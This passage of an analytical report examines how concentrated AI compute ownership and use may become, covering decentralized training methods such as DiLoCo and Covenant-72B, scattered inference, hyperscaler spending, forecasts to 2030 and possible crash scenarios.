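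Secret methods tend to leak, or rivals rediscover them. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then competitors work out what it did and catch up. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivaled leading American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks don't directly test Amodei's claim, but they suggest that a lead built on secret methods is hard to keep without a lead in compute.

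### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

When DeepSeek's models became widely known in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, partly because investors feared that more efficient AI would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes.

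Whether this happens with AI depends on how strongly people respond to lower prices. Suppose a task comes to need a tenth as much compute, its price falls tenfold, and each 1% cut in price raises use by about ε percent. Then:

new demand for compute ÷ old demand = 10^(ε − 1)

At ε = 0.5, demand for compute falls by about two-thirds. At ε = 1.5, it roughly triples, so chip owners gain from an algorithm that someone else may have invented.

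So far the market looks more like the second case. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Yet companies kept buying more chips. The amount of AI compute they add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Chip rents also rose in early 2026.

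This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Customers also want better models, and companies buy chips for research that doesn't serve customers yet. Prices can fall for reasons other than efficiency, such as stronger competition or investors covering a company's losses. But there is no sign yet that efficient algorithms are making large stocks of chips less valuable.

### Fixed thresholds and contests

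Some uses of AI need a certain level of capability and gain little from more. Programs have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model hardly helps. Some dangerous uses are similar, because an attacker needs only a model good enough to succeed. GLM 5.3 built its Firefox attacks for about $1,000 each. If the cost fell as fast as Roodman and Bye's benchmark prices, the same attack would cost about $77 a year later. Some dangerous models might need little compute even today. Training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute as training GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

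Replacing a government's staff also has a compute threshold, because a ministry has a limited amount of work to do. If 1,000 chips could do that work today and the compute needed for it fell 2.8-fold a year, about 125 chips would be enough in two years. More governments could then run a ministry without its officials, including governments that own very little compute. More efficient algorithms would therefore spread this ability to more countries, but they would also make it easier to concentrate power within each one.

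In a contest, the result depends on relative strength, so a weaker side gains little if its opponent improves equally. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of financial trading and lawsuits, where even a small advantage can bring most of the reward. Military competition and political persuasion can work similarly. Better algorithms don't change the ratio of compute between rivals, and if they help large training runs more than small ones, they increase the leader's advantage.

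Cybersecurity combines the two cases. A large developer usually discovers a dangerous capability before it spreads, and can use the head start to find and fix software flaws. Browser users, for example, are safer if the fixes reach them before attackers get a model good enough to exploit the flaws. A head start helps less in biology, where even a superior model may not quickly find a treatment for a threat that a weaker model helped design.

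On present evidence, more efficient algorithms spread capabilities that become dangerous at a fixed threshold, but they don't remove the largest owners' advantage in contests. Three findings could overturn the conclusion about contests. First, if a leading company tested its newest algorithms at 1% of its usual training compute and they saved proportionally more compute than at full scale, small developers would be gaining ground. Second, if models trained with far less compute won realistic contests against larger models about as often as they lost, even when the larger models' owners could run many more copies, the advantage would have reached a ceiling. Third, if chip rental prices and purchases fell as AI became more efficient, while AI use kept growing, owning a large stock of chips would be worth less.

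The claim about fixed thresholds would be wrong if defenders improved faster than attackers' costs fell. Researchers could check this by repeating the Firefox test every year on the newest version, using the best open-weight model. If a working attack still cost $1,000 or more after several years, cheaper AI would not have made that attack easier.

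## Can scattered computers replace large data centers?

If people could train and run advanced models on many small clusters, or even home computers, connected by the internet, they would depend less on the owners of large data centers. But ordinary training needs very fast connections, and somebody would still have to gather enough chips.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

During training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different part of a batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every weight. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, or their copies will drift apart. The Transformer news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips sharing these updates several times a second.

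A model with 100 billion parameters has 100 billion numbers in its gradient. At two bytes each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 0.125 gigabytes a second:

200 ÷ 0.125 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that DeepSeek-V3's training took about 235,000 steps. With a 27-minute exchange after every step, a run that long would spend almost 12 years sending data. Links between machines in a data center can carry 3.2 terabits a second, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), so the same exchange takes half a second there.

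Ordinary training also makes every machine wait for the slowest one. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that even in a purpose-built cluster, Meta's largest Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Home computers drop out far more often than machines in such a cluster.

### Training alone for hundreds of steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, found a way for sites to exchange updates much less often. The method works in rounds:

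1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for about 500 steps, using its fast local links.
3. It compares its new weights with the starting ones to find the total change.
4. The sites average their changes and apply the average to the starting weights, along with some momentum from earlier rounds.
5. Every site receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

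Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two sites finish the round with 0.56 and 0.52. The average change is 0.04, so the shared weight becomes 0.54 before any momentum is applied. With 500 steps in each round, sending the data in the earlier example would take about nine days instead of 12 years.

In the main experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained the ordinary way with the same data and compute. But the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters.

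Later results suggest that adding sites has a cost. Epoch AI used *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) to estimate that going from one site to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, matching a single data center with 10,000 sites would take about six times as much compute:

1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 6

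That extrapolates a long way from eight sites, so the real penalty could be quite different.

### Sending less data

DiLoCo sends less data in total, but still in large bursts. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a version that sends the weights one piece at a time while training continues.

Sites can also compress what they send. In the method that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used, each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes. It uses 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number, this reduces the data by a factor of:

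(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

The site saves the changes it didn't send and adds them to the next round's changes, so they aren't lost. The 100-billion-parameter example starts from 16-bit numbers, so the saving there would be half as large, but each site's 27-minute transfer would still shrink to about 22 seconds.

A newer version of DiLoCo lets sites train without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With eight groups training separately, the chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary training. In tests of models with up to 9 billion parameters, the method matched the quality of ordinary training.

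All these methods require each site to hold the whole model. The startup Pluralis Research instead gives each machine a few layers of the model, and each machine passes its results to the next. This lets someone with a single graphics card help train a model too big for the card's memory.

### The largest runs so far

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to calculate the gradient. For Covenant-72B, that gives:

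6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Covenant-72B is the largest model known to have been pre-trained over the internet. The table compares it with three others. Lidin and colleagues ran the tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Operations | Contributors | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 30 providers, with up to 112 H100s at once | 33% on MMLU; Meta's Llama 2 7B scored 42% with 1.4 times the compute |
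| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants only | 24% on MMLU |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70, with up to 20 in each round | 67% on MMLU; Llama 2 70B scored 66% with 1.75 times the compute |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 330 machines, plus the company's own | Predicted text slightly worse than a similar model in one cluster |

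Covenant-72B is good evidence that the method works at this size. Its sites spent only 70 seconds exchanging data for every 20 minutes of training. But the comparison with Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of using the internet, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and developers have better training data now.

Each contributor to Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which would cost about $400,000 at the price of the similar GB200, so the contributors weren't hobbyists either. About 17 of them took part in an average round. If each had the minimum, they used 136 chips in total, fewer than two GB200 racks hold.

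Pluralis-8B came closer to using ordinary people's computers, since most of the contributors' machines had consumer graphics cards. But the typical contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of system memory, many times what a home computer has, which suggests that many were servers. All the machines together had the peak speed of about 40 H100s, and Pluralis's own machines supplied at least 30% of that. Avraham and colleagues put the system's efficiency at 63% of an H100 cluster's.

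Reinforcement learning is easier to run on scattered computers than pre-training. A model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Separate machines can generate attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model, so they don't need to exchange updates at every step. For *INTELLECT-2* (2025), Prime Intellect used this method to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The project used more than 800 machines, according to Epoch AI, and generating attempts took four times as much compute as updating the weights.

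Prime Intellect trained the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized cluster. The company now also sells hosted training and inference. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes a software project that used more than 200 billion tokens from the company's inference service.

### How far behind the frontier?

Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run in 2025. The gap has probably grown since, because Epoch AI found that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest runs in late 2026 use about 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did.

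Runs over the internet have grown faster in the long term, about 20-fold a year since 2020. With a thousandfold gap, the catch-up formula from the chip supply chain gives:

log(1,000) ÷ log(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI's own figure for closing the gap was five and a half years from December 2025, or mid-2031. Recent growth looks slower, though. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect finished about 15 months earlier. That is a little over fivefold growth a year, about the same as at the frontier, so the gap would hardly close at that rate. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but including the much smaller Pluralis-8B doesn't change it.

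Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how far this growth could go. At its peak, the volunteer project Folding@home, which simulates proteins, performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips and buildings could support a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Frontier runs growing fivefold a year would have passed that size in the summer of 2026.

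From these comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that networks like Prime Intellect's could grow 30- to 3,000-fold but were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It thinks finding enough compute is a bigger problem than bandwidth. The networks could still produce useful open-weight models, especially as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

### One owner with many sites

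*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers that train across their own distant data centers from communities that train over the internet. Both spread chips over many places, but only community training might also spread them among many owners. If Google moved a million chips from one site to 23, its share of the world's compute would not change.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* shows how a company might do this. It describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas plant with spare capacity. About 4,800 kilometers of private fiber-optic cable would connect them. The cable and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centers, and training would take at most 5% longer. The chips alone would cost about $150 billion.

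With links that fast, the sites could exchange gradients after every step and wouldn't need DiLoCo. Google has already split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. In an experiment with slower links, Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions.

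These methods may help the largest owners most. A company that can't get ten gigawatts in one place can use smaller amounts in many places, and a town that rejects a data center has less power to stop the training run. The company can also use chips that would otherwise sit idle. In one test of Decoupled DiLoCo, extra chips were available for half the work and quadrupled the number of groups during that time. They shortened training by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a paper from Pluralis Research, which wants to train models over the internet, describes Google's method as aimed at "centralized but highly distributed systems".

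Community runs can have central points of control too. Pluralis allowed about 60 outside machines at a time and decided which layers each one trained. Of the 612 internet addresses that asked to join, 404 never got in. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable chips apply, but a validator program selected which participants' updates to use, and participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage. A government could try to stop either run by ordering a single company to withdraw, although people with copies of the weights and software could start again.

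### Scattered inference

Running a finished model is easier to spread across scattered computers than training it, because copies that serve different users don't have to exchange anything. Small models can run on a single home computer, but the best open-weight models don't fit on one graphics card.

Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes, enough to fill 21 cards that hold 24 gigabytes each, before storing any users' data. If the cards were in different homes, every token would pass through all 21 in turn. At 15 milliseconds per step, that takes about 0.3 seconds, so a user would get about three tokens a second instead of the 50 in the earlier example. The cards could serve other users in the meantime, so this setup is more practical for work that nobody is waiting for, such as generating training data.

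Users also have to trust strangers. Whoever runs the model can usually read the prompts, and could save money by secretly substituting a smaller model. A network can catch some cheating by repeating a sample of the work on other machines. Repeating 5% of the work adds about 5% to the cost, but doesn't stop operators from reading prompts. Companies with confidential data will probably prefer a cloud provider they can sue.

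*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes splitting a model's weights among participants so that nobody can assemble a working copy. This would protect the people who paid for the training, but someone excluded from the network couldn't download the model and run it elsewhere, as they could with open weights.

Running AI models on scattered home computers can be cheap when people already own the graphics cards, but a home computer that serves one user at a time wastes much of its electricity and capacity. American households also pay about 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly twice the price in the earlier data center example.

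David and Daniil Liberman are more optimistic. In *We watched social media concentrate* (2026), they argue that open networks could make hyperscalers "optional" and limit any single company's power. They helped create Gonka, a decentralized inference network, and have a commercial interest in that conclusion. So do Prime Intellect, Pluralis and Covenant AI, whose employees wrote much of the research on these runs.

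The Libermans' argument is plausible for a small customer, who could switch to Gonka when a cloud company raises its prices. But Gonka can limit prices only if it has enough spare capacity, and they don't say how much it has. They also point to Bitcoin as a network with no central gatekeeper. Anyone can mine Bitcoin, but a few mining pools now produce most of its new blocks. Miners can switch pools, which limits the pools' power, but open participation didn't prevent this concentration.

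### How much compute do other people own?

At the end of 2025, owners other than the hyperscalers, CoreWeave, xAI and Chinese companies had about 17% of the world's AI compute, or about 3.4 million H100-equivalents. That count excludes consumer devices. The table gives a rough estimate of how much these devices might add, using round guesses for their number and their speed in 8-bit operations.

| Devices | Number | Operations per second, each | Total in H100-equivalents | Main problem |
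|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computers with at least 24 GB of graphics memory | 3 million | 500 trillion | 750,000 | Owners must agree to share them |
| Other gaming computers | 100 million | 100 trillion | 5 million | Too little memory |
| Recent smartphones | 1 billion | 35 trillion | 17.5 million | Heat, batteries and memory |

The phones' combined peak speed nearly matches that of all the AI chips companies had sold by the end of 2025. In practice, the phones would contribute very little because they overheat and can hold only small models. The high-memory gaming computers are the most useful group, and together they have slightly less compute than CoreWeave.

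Only a small part of that would ever be available. If one in fifty owners shared a computer for half of each day, the network would have on average:

750,000 × 1/50 × 1/2 = 7,500 H100-equivalents

That could be valuable to universities and small companies, but OpenAI used more than 200 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Folding@home, which attracted huge numbers of volunteers during the COVID-19 pandemic, peaked at about the computing power of 4,000 H100s running at 30% utilization. Today's graphics cards are much faster, but people may be less willing to donate electricity to an AI company than to medical research.

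A network could pay its contributors instead, as Covenant AI did with cryptocurrency. It would have to compete with everyone else who wants to rent chips, and most of the payments would go to whoever owned the most chips. The 3.4 million H100-equivalents in smaller data centers would be easier to coordinate than millions of home computers, since a few dozen contracts could cover a large part of them. But their owners already rent many of them to other customers, and the coordinator would need as much money as any other large tenant.

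Finding one rich donor can be easier than pooling scattered computers. In September 2026, the nonprofit Open Athena began training an open model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens. The training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B required. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the compute was a gift from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori.

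Scattered networks also depend on the same chip suppliers as the hyperscalers. Every graphics card that Pluralis accepted from contributors was an Nvidia model.

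## How concentrated will compute ownership be by 2030?

By 2030, ownership of compute could become more concentrated while its use becomes less concentrated, or the reverse. Its spread across countries could change independently of both. For example, if Microsoft built its next data center in Malaysia instead of Texas, more compute would be outside the United States, but Microsoft would own the same amount.

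The five largest owners' share of compute rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. Spending plans are a better guide to 2030 than extending that trend in a straight line, which would put the share above 90% by the end of that year. Seven quarters of data are too few to support a forecast that long.

### What the hyperscalers are spending

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put more than $210 billion into capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the full year have grown since January:

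| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | At least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this money goes to AI chips. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending in the third quarter. About 35% of Google's infrastructure spending went to data centers rather than the servers and networking equipment inside them.

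The companies expect to spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion. According to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, analysts expect spending to rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030.

### Could two developers use 80% of the world's compute?

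Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and illustrates what would happen if they kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples:

share after t years = 0.20 × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Their share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. After six years it would be 112%, so the trend has to slow before then.

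The assumption of fourfold growth is based on OpenAI's growth in 2024 and 2025. In testimony, Greg Brockman put OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, about three times as much as in 2025. Internally, OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, a little more slowly than before.

Money would run out before the arithmetic did. Once the two developers used nearly all the world's compute, they could quadruple theirs only if the world's total quadrupled too. Epoch AI finds that a dollar buys about 30% more AI compute each year, so spending would have to grow by:

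4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1 times a year

At that rate, spending would grow from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a quarter of today's world economy. Epoch AI says only that spending would have to more than double each year, but even doubling would bring it to $8 trillion by 2030. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

The analysts' spending forecasts suggest the limit could arrive much sooner than in Epoch AI's illustration. The table below starts with 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, two-thirds of them added that year. It assumes that additions rise in line with hyperscaler spending and the 30% yearly improvement, and that no chips wear out.

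| Year | Hyperscaler spending | World's compute at year end (H100-equivalents) | Growth in the year | Two developers' share if they quadruple every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 20 million | 3-fold | 20% |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 52 million | 2.6-fold | 31% |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 112 million | 2.1-fold | 57% |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 196 million | 1.8-fold | Over 100% |
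| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 297 million | 1.5-fold | Impossible |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 439 million | 1.5-fold | Impossible |

On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic's compute growth would have to slow by 2028. It would probably have to slow earlier, because Google and Meta own more than a third of the world's compute and need much of it for advertising, search and their own models. If the two developers' compute grew a third faster than the world's for only two more years and then kept pace, their share would level off at about 36%.

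### How good were earlier forecasts?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published detailed projections in April 2025 as background to its scenario *AI 2027*. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated how much compute each large owner had at the end of 2024 and how much it would add in 2025. Adding the two gives a forecast for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's later estimates can test:

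| Owner | Forecast for the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole world | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Google | 4.0 million | About 5 million |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | Just under 3.5 million |
| Amazon | 3.5 million | About 2.5 million |
| Meta | 2.7 million | About 2.3 million |
| xAI | 1.5 million | About 550,000 |

Dean's forecast of the world total was close partly because two errors canceled out. Dean thought the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and would roughly double that number. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had fewer than 7 million and that the number then tripled. The forecast for xAI was almost three times too high because it relied on the company's announcement that it would spend about $30 billion on AI servers that year. This is a reason to discount announced plans in other forecasts too.

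Dean predicted compute users' shares more accurately, expecting the leading AI company to have about 9% of the world's compute in late 2025. OpenAI had just under 9% of all the compute sold by then.

In the same forecast, ownership of compute becomes slightly less concentrated by the end of 2027, while its use becomes much more concentrated. Microsoft, Google and Amazon would each own 18% of the world's compute, Meta and xAI 9% each, and the leading AI developer 6%. Those six would contribute about 1,170 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, slightly less than the five largest owners did at the end of 2025. OpenAI would use 20% of compute, Google's AI developers 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AI developers 6%. These five would contribute about 960 points, nearly three times the contribution of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. The 12% for xAI already looks too high,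 since SpaceX now rents much of that compute to Anthropic.

Concentration by country may hardly change. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, projects that in 2031 the United States will have just under 70% of the world's AI compute, China about 15%, Europe slightly over 5% and the rest of the world about 11%. The American and Chinese shares alone give a concentration index of about 5,000, compared with 5,300 for the compute added since 2022. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because Chinese chips use more power for the same work. By this measure China already has about 11%, twice its share in H100-equivalents.

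Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 gigawatts worldwide by 2031, up from 30 at the start of 2026. The AI Futures Project had expected 435 by 2030. Europe 2031 lowered the figure mainly because it forecasts that a shortage of EUV lithography machines will slow chip production.

### What favors the largest owners

Large companies can borrow at lower interest rates than small ones. Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana cost $27 billion, and the bonds that financed it yielded 6.58%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. If a neocloud had to pay 10% on the same amount, it would owe about $920 million more in interest a year.

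This advantage is shrinking as the hyperscalers use up their cash. Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than they took in during the third quarter of 2026. Over the previous twelve months, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital investment, 70% less than a year earlier. The European Central Bank estimates that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and Nvidia, have more than $4 trillion of commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, many of them promises to rent data centers that others are building.

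Those arrangements also make legal ownership a less reliable sign of who controls a data center. The investment firm Blue Owl took 80% of the joint venture that built Hyperion, but Meta decides what to run there. By 2030, funds and lenders could legally own a large part of the world's data centers while the same few companies use them.

Big buyers can also reserve chips and electricity years ahead. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times what it plans to invest this year. Amazon's cloud is sold out into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026). A new competitor has to wait behind those orders or pay extra.

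Designing their own chips gives the largest owners a further advantage. Dean estimated that in 2024 Google paid about $22,000 per H100-equivalent because it designs its own TPUs, while Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI paid $36,000 to $39,000. A dollar therefore bought Google at least 1.6 times as much compute. Dean expected most of this gap to close in 2025, as Nvidia's newer chips lowered the other companies' price to about $23,000. Amazon has since expanded its use of Trainium, and S&P Global (2026) describes Microsoft's second-generation Maia chip as part of the same strategy. Smaller owners can't easily do the same, because designing chips pays off only for a company with an enormous amount of work to run on them.

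### What could spread ownership

Neoclouds could grow quickly if developers keep looking for suppliers that don't compete with them, but neoclouds' finances are fragile. The credit rating agency Moody's warned in 2026 that spending plans could "threaten credit quality" at CoreWeave and the hyperscalers, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Nvidia has invested in several of its customers and backed their loans, and neoclouds depend on that help far more than Google does. Nvidia now promises to be "disciplined and selective" about such support, as Croucher (2026) reports in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*.

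Amazon has another advantage over neoclouds. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that customers who buy AI services also buy more of Amazon's ordinary storage, networking and computing. A neocloud that mostly rents out AI chips earns little from these other services, so it has less income to rely on if chip rents drop.

AI developers could also become large owners. Anthropic leases the chips for its own new sites, but it has also ordered TPUs to own. Dean expected the leading developer to spend about $90 billion on its own chips by the end of 2027, funded by revenue of $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue passed that rate in the third quarter of 2026, sooner than Dean expected. If developers owned their chips, there would be one or two more large owners, and the largest users could keep their compute if a company they lease from tried to cut them off.

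Competition among chip designers has a mixed effect on concentration. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, which gives buyers an alternative to Nvidia and spreads ownership of the chips. But the sales also bring money to Google, which already owns the most compute.

### National and public programs

Governments have announced many computing programs, most of them small by a hyperscaler's standards. The conversions below assume that each Blackwell chip, from Nvidia's generation after the H100, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and that planned programs will use Blackwell or similar chips.

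| Program | Chips | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | About 5,400 | Running since 2025 |
| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | About 24,000 | Running since 2025 |
| IndiaAI Mission | About 38,000, mostly owned by private companies | Roughly 38,000 | The government subsidizes their use |
| South Korean government | About 50,000 | 125,000 | Announced in October 2025 |
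| Solstice, US Department of Energy | 100,000 | 250,000 | Announced in October 2025 |
| EU "AI gigafactories" | Up to five sites with about 100,000 each | 1.25 million | Proposed in 2025 |

Together these programs come to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, less than Broadcom shipped for Google's TPUs in one quarter of 2026. Even if the unfinished projects used chips four times as fast, the total would be under 2% of the 439 million projected for 2030. Public compute could still keep a government from losing all access to AI, since JUPITER alone could run more than enough copies of a model to handle a large ministry's paperwork.

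Much larger projects are under way with private money and government backing. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced campuses in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The UAE's 5-gigawatt campus alone could hold about 4.6 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power, nearly as many as Google owned at the end of 2025. But Amazon added 3.8 gigawatts in twelve months, according to S&P Global (2025), and has been adding capacity faster since. Some of these campuses will never open, and American companies will operate a large part of the rest.

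An ambitious policy could change Europe's position more. In Europe 2031's optimistic scenario, Europe triples its share of the world's compute to 15%, with about nine points of that coming from the United States. Most of the new capacity wouldn't open until 2030 or 2031, even if governments had committed to it in 2026.

### Would a crash help the strongest owners?

In mid-November 2026, the Nasdaq index fell 10% in its worst week since 2020, before recovering some of the loss. Earlier that month, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, had warned in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that an AI bust like those of the railroads could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators acted first.

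For example, a neocloud might borrow $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips. Each year it earns $3 billion after running costs and owes its lenders $2.5 billion. If a glut cuts those earnings by 40%, to $1.8 billion, it can't pay, and the lenders sell the chips for $4 billion. The buyer can then rent them out at prices that would ruin any competitor that had paid $10 billion for the same chips.

Ownership of American railroads became more concentrated after the Panic of 1873. Kshirsagar notes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. After the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002, larger carriers such as Verizon bought failed competitors' networks.

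The usual reply is that overbuilding makes infrastructure cheap for everyone else. Many telecom companies went bankrupt, but their fiber-optic cables stayed in the ground, and the cheap bandwidth later helped internet companies such as Netflix grow. A glut of chips could likewise let startups and universities rent compute they can't afford today.

Kshirsagar doubts that AI will repeat this, because fiber lasts for decades while AI chips have useful lives of one to three years, so newcomers who bought old chips cheaply would compete against companies with much better ones. That estimate of chip life seems too short. Leading chips stay in use for frontier training for about four years, Google expects its servers to last six, and older chips can run open-weight models even longer. Buildings and grid connections last longer still, and they might be the most valuable assets a bankrupt owner could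 sell. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy such assets cheaply.

Wheeler's argument also holds only if the strongest companies still have money when prices fall, which is less certain than it was a year ago. The European Central Bank warns that if earnings disappoint, the debts behind the AI buildout would gradually move onto the hyperscalers' own balance sheets. It also notes that Alphabet and Amazon have recently made profits by revaluing their stakes in Anthropic, and a crash would reverse those gains. Microsoft and Google could probably still outbid a startup, but perhaps not an oil-rich government's investment fund.

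A glut would lower prices for new tenants but put tenants with long contracts at a disadvantage. Anthropic would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft its minimum payments, while a new competitor could rent the same kind of chips at the lower rate. Many more companies could therefore be using the chips while fewer own them. But prices would stay low only until the surplus ran out, and the remaining owners would then face less competition.

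AI companies' share prices can fall without people using less AI. *After the AI Bubble Crashes* (Baker, 2026) reports that China's index of AI technology companies has dropped 40% even as Chinese models have gained a larger share of the world market.

### Three scenarios for 2030

**A few developers use most of the compute.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together use more than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic, the two independent developers, own a growing share of what they use. The hyperscalers' share of ownership falls slightly, to perhaps 60 or 65%. This looks like the most likely of the three scenarios, at about 45%, because developers' revenue is growing so quickly. It would look more likely still if, in 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic were still adding compute faster than the rest of the world and had more of the chips on their own balance sheets. Outsiders can check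 this for Anthropic, which now has to publish quarterly accounts.

**The hyperscalers pull further ahead.** The five largest own at least 75% of AI compute and rent it to many customers, none of them dominant. They could reach that share by outspending everyone else or by buying bankrupt competitors after a crash. The chance of this is about 35%, and it would rise if Epoch AI's count for the end of 2027 put their share well above 71%, or if Google, Microsoft and Amazon were the main buyers when neoclouds failed.

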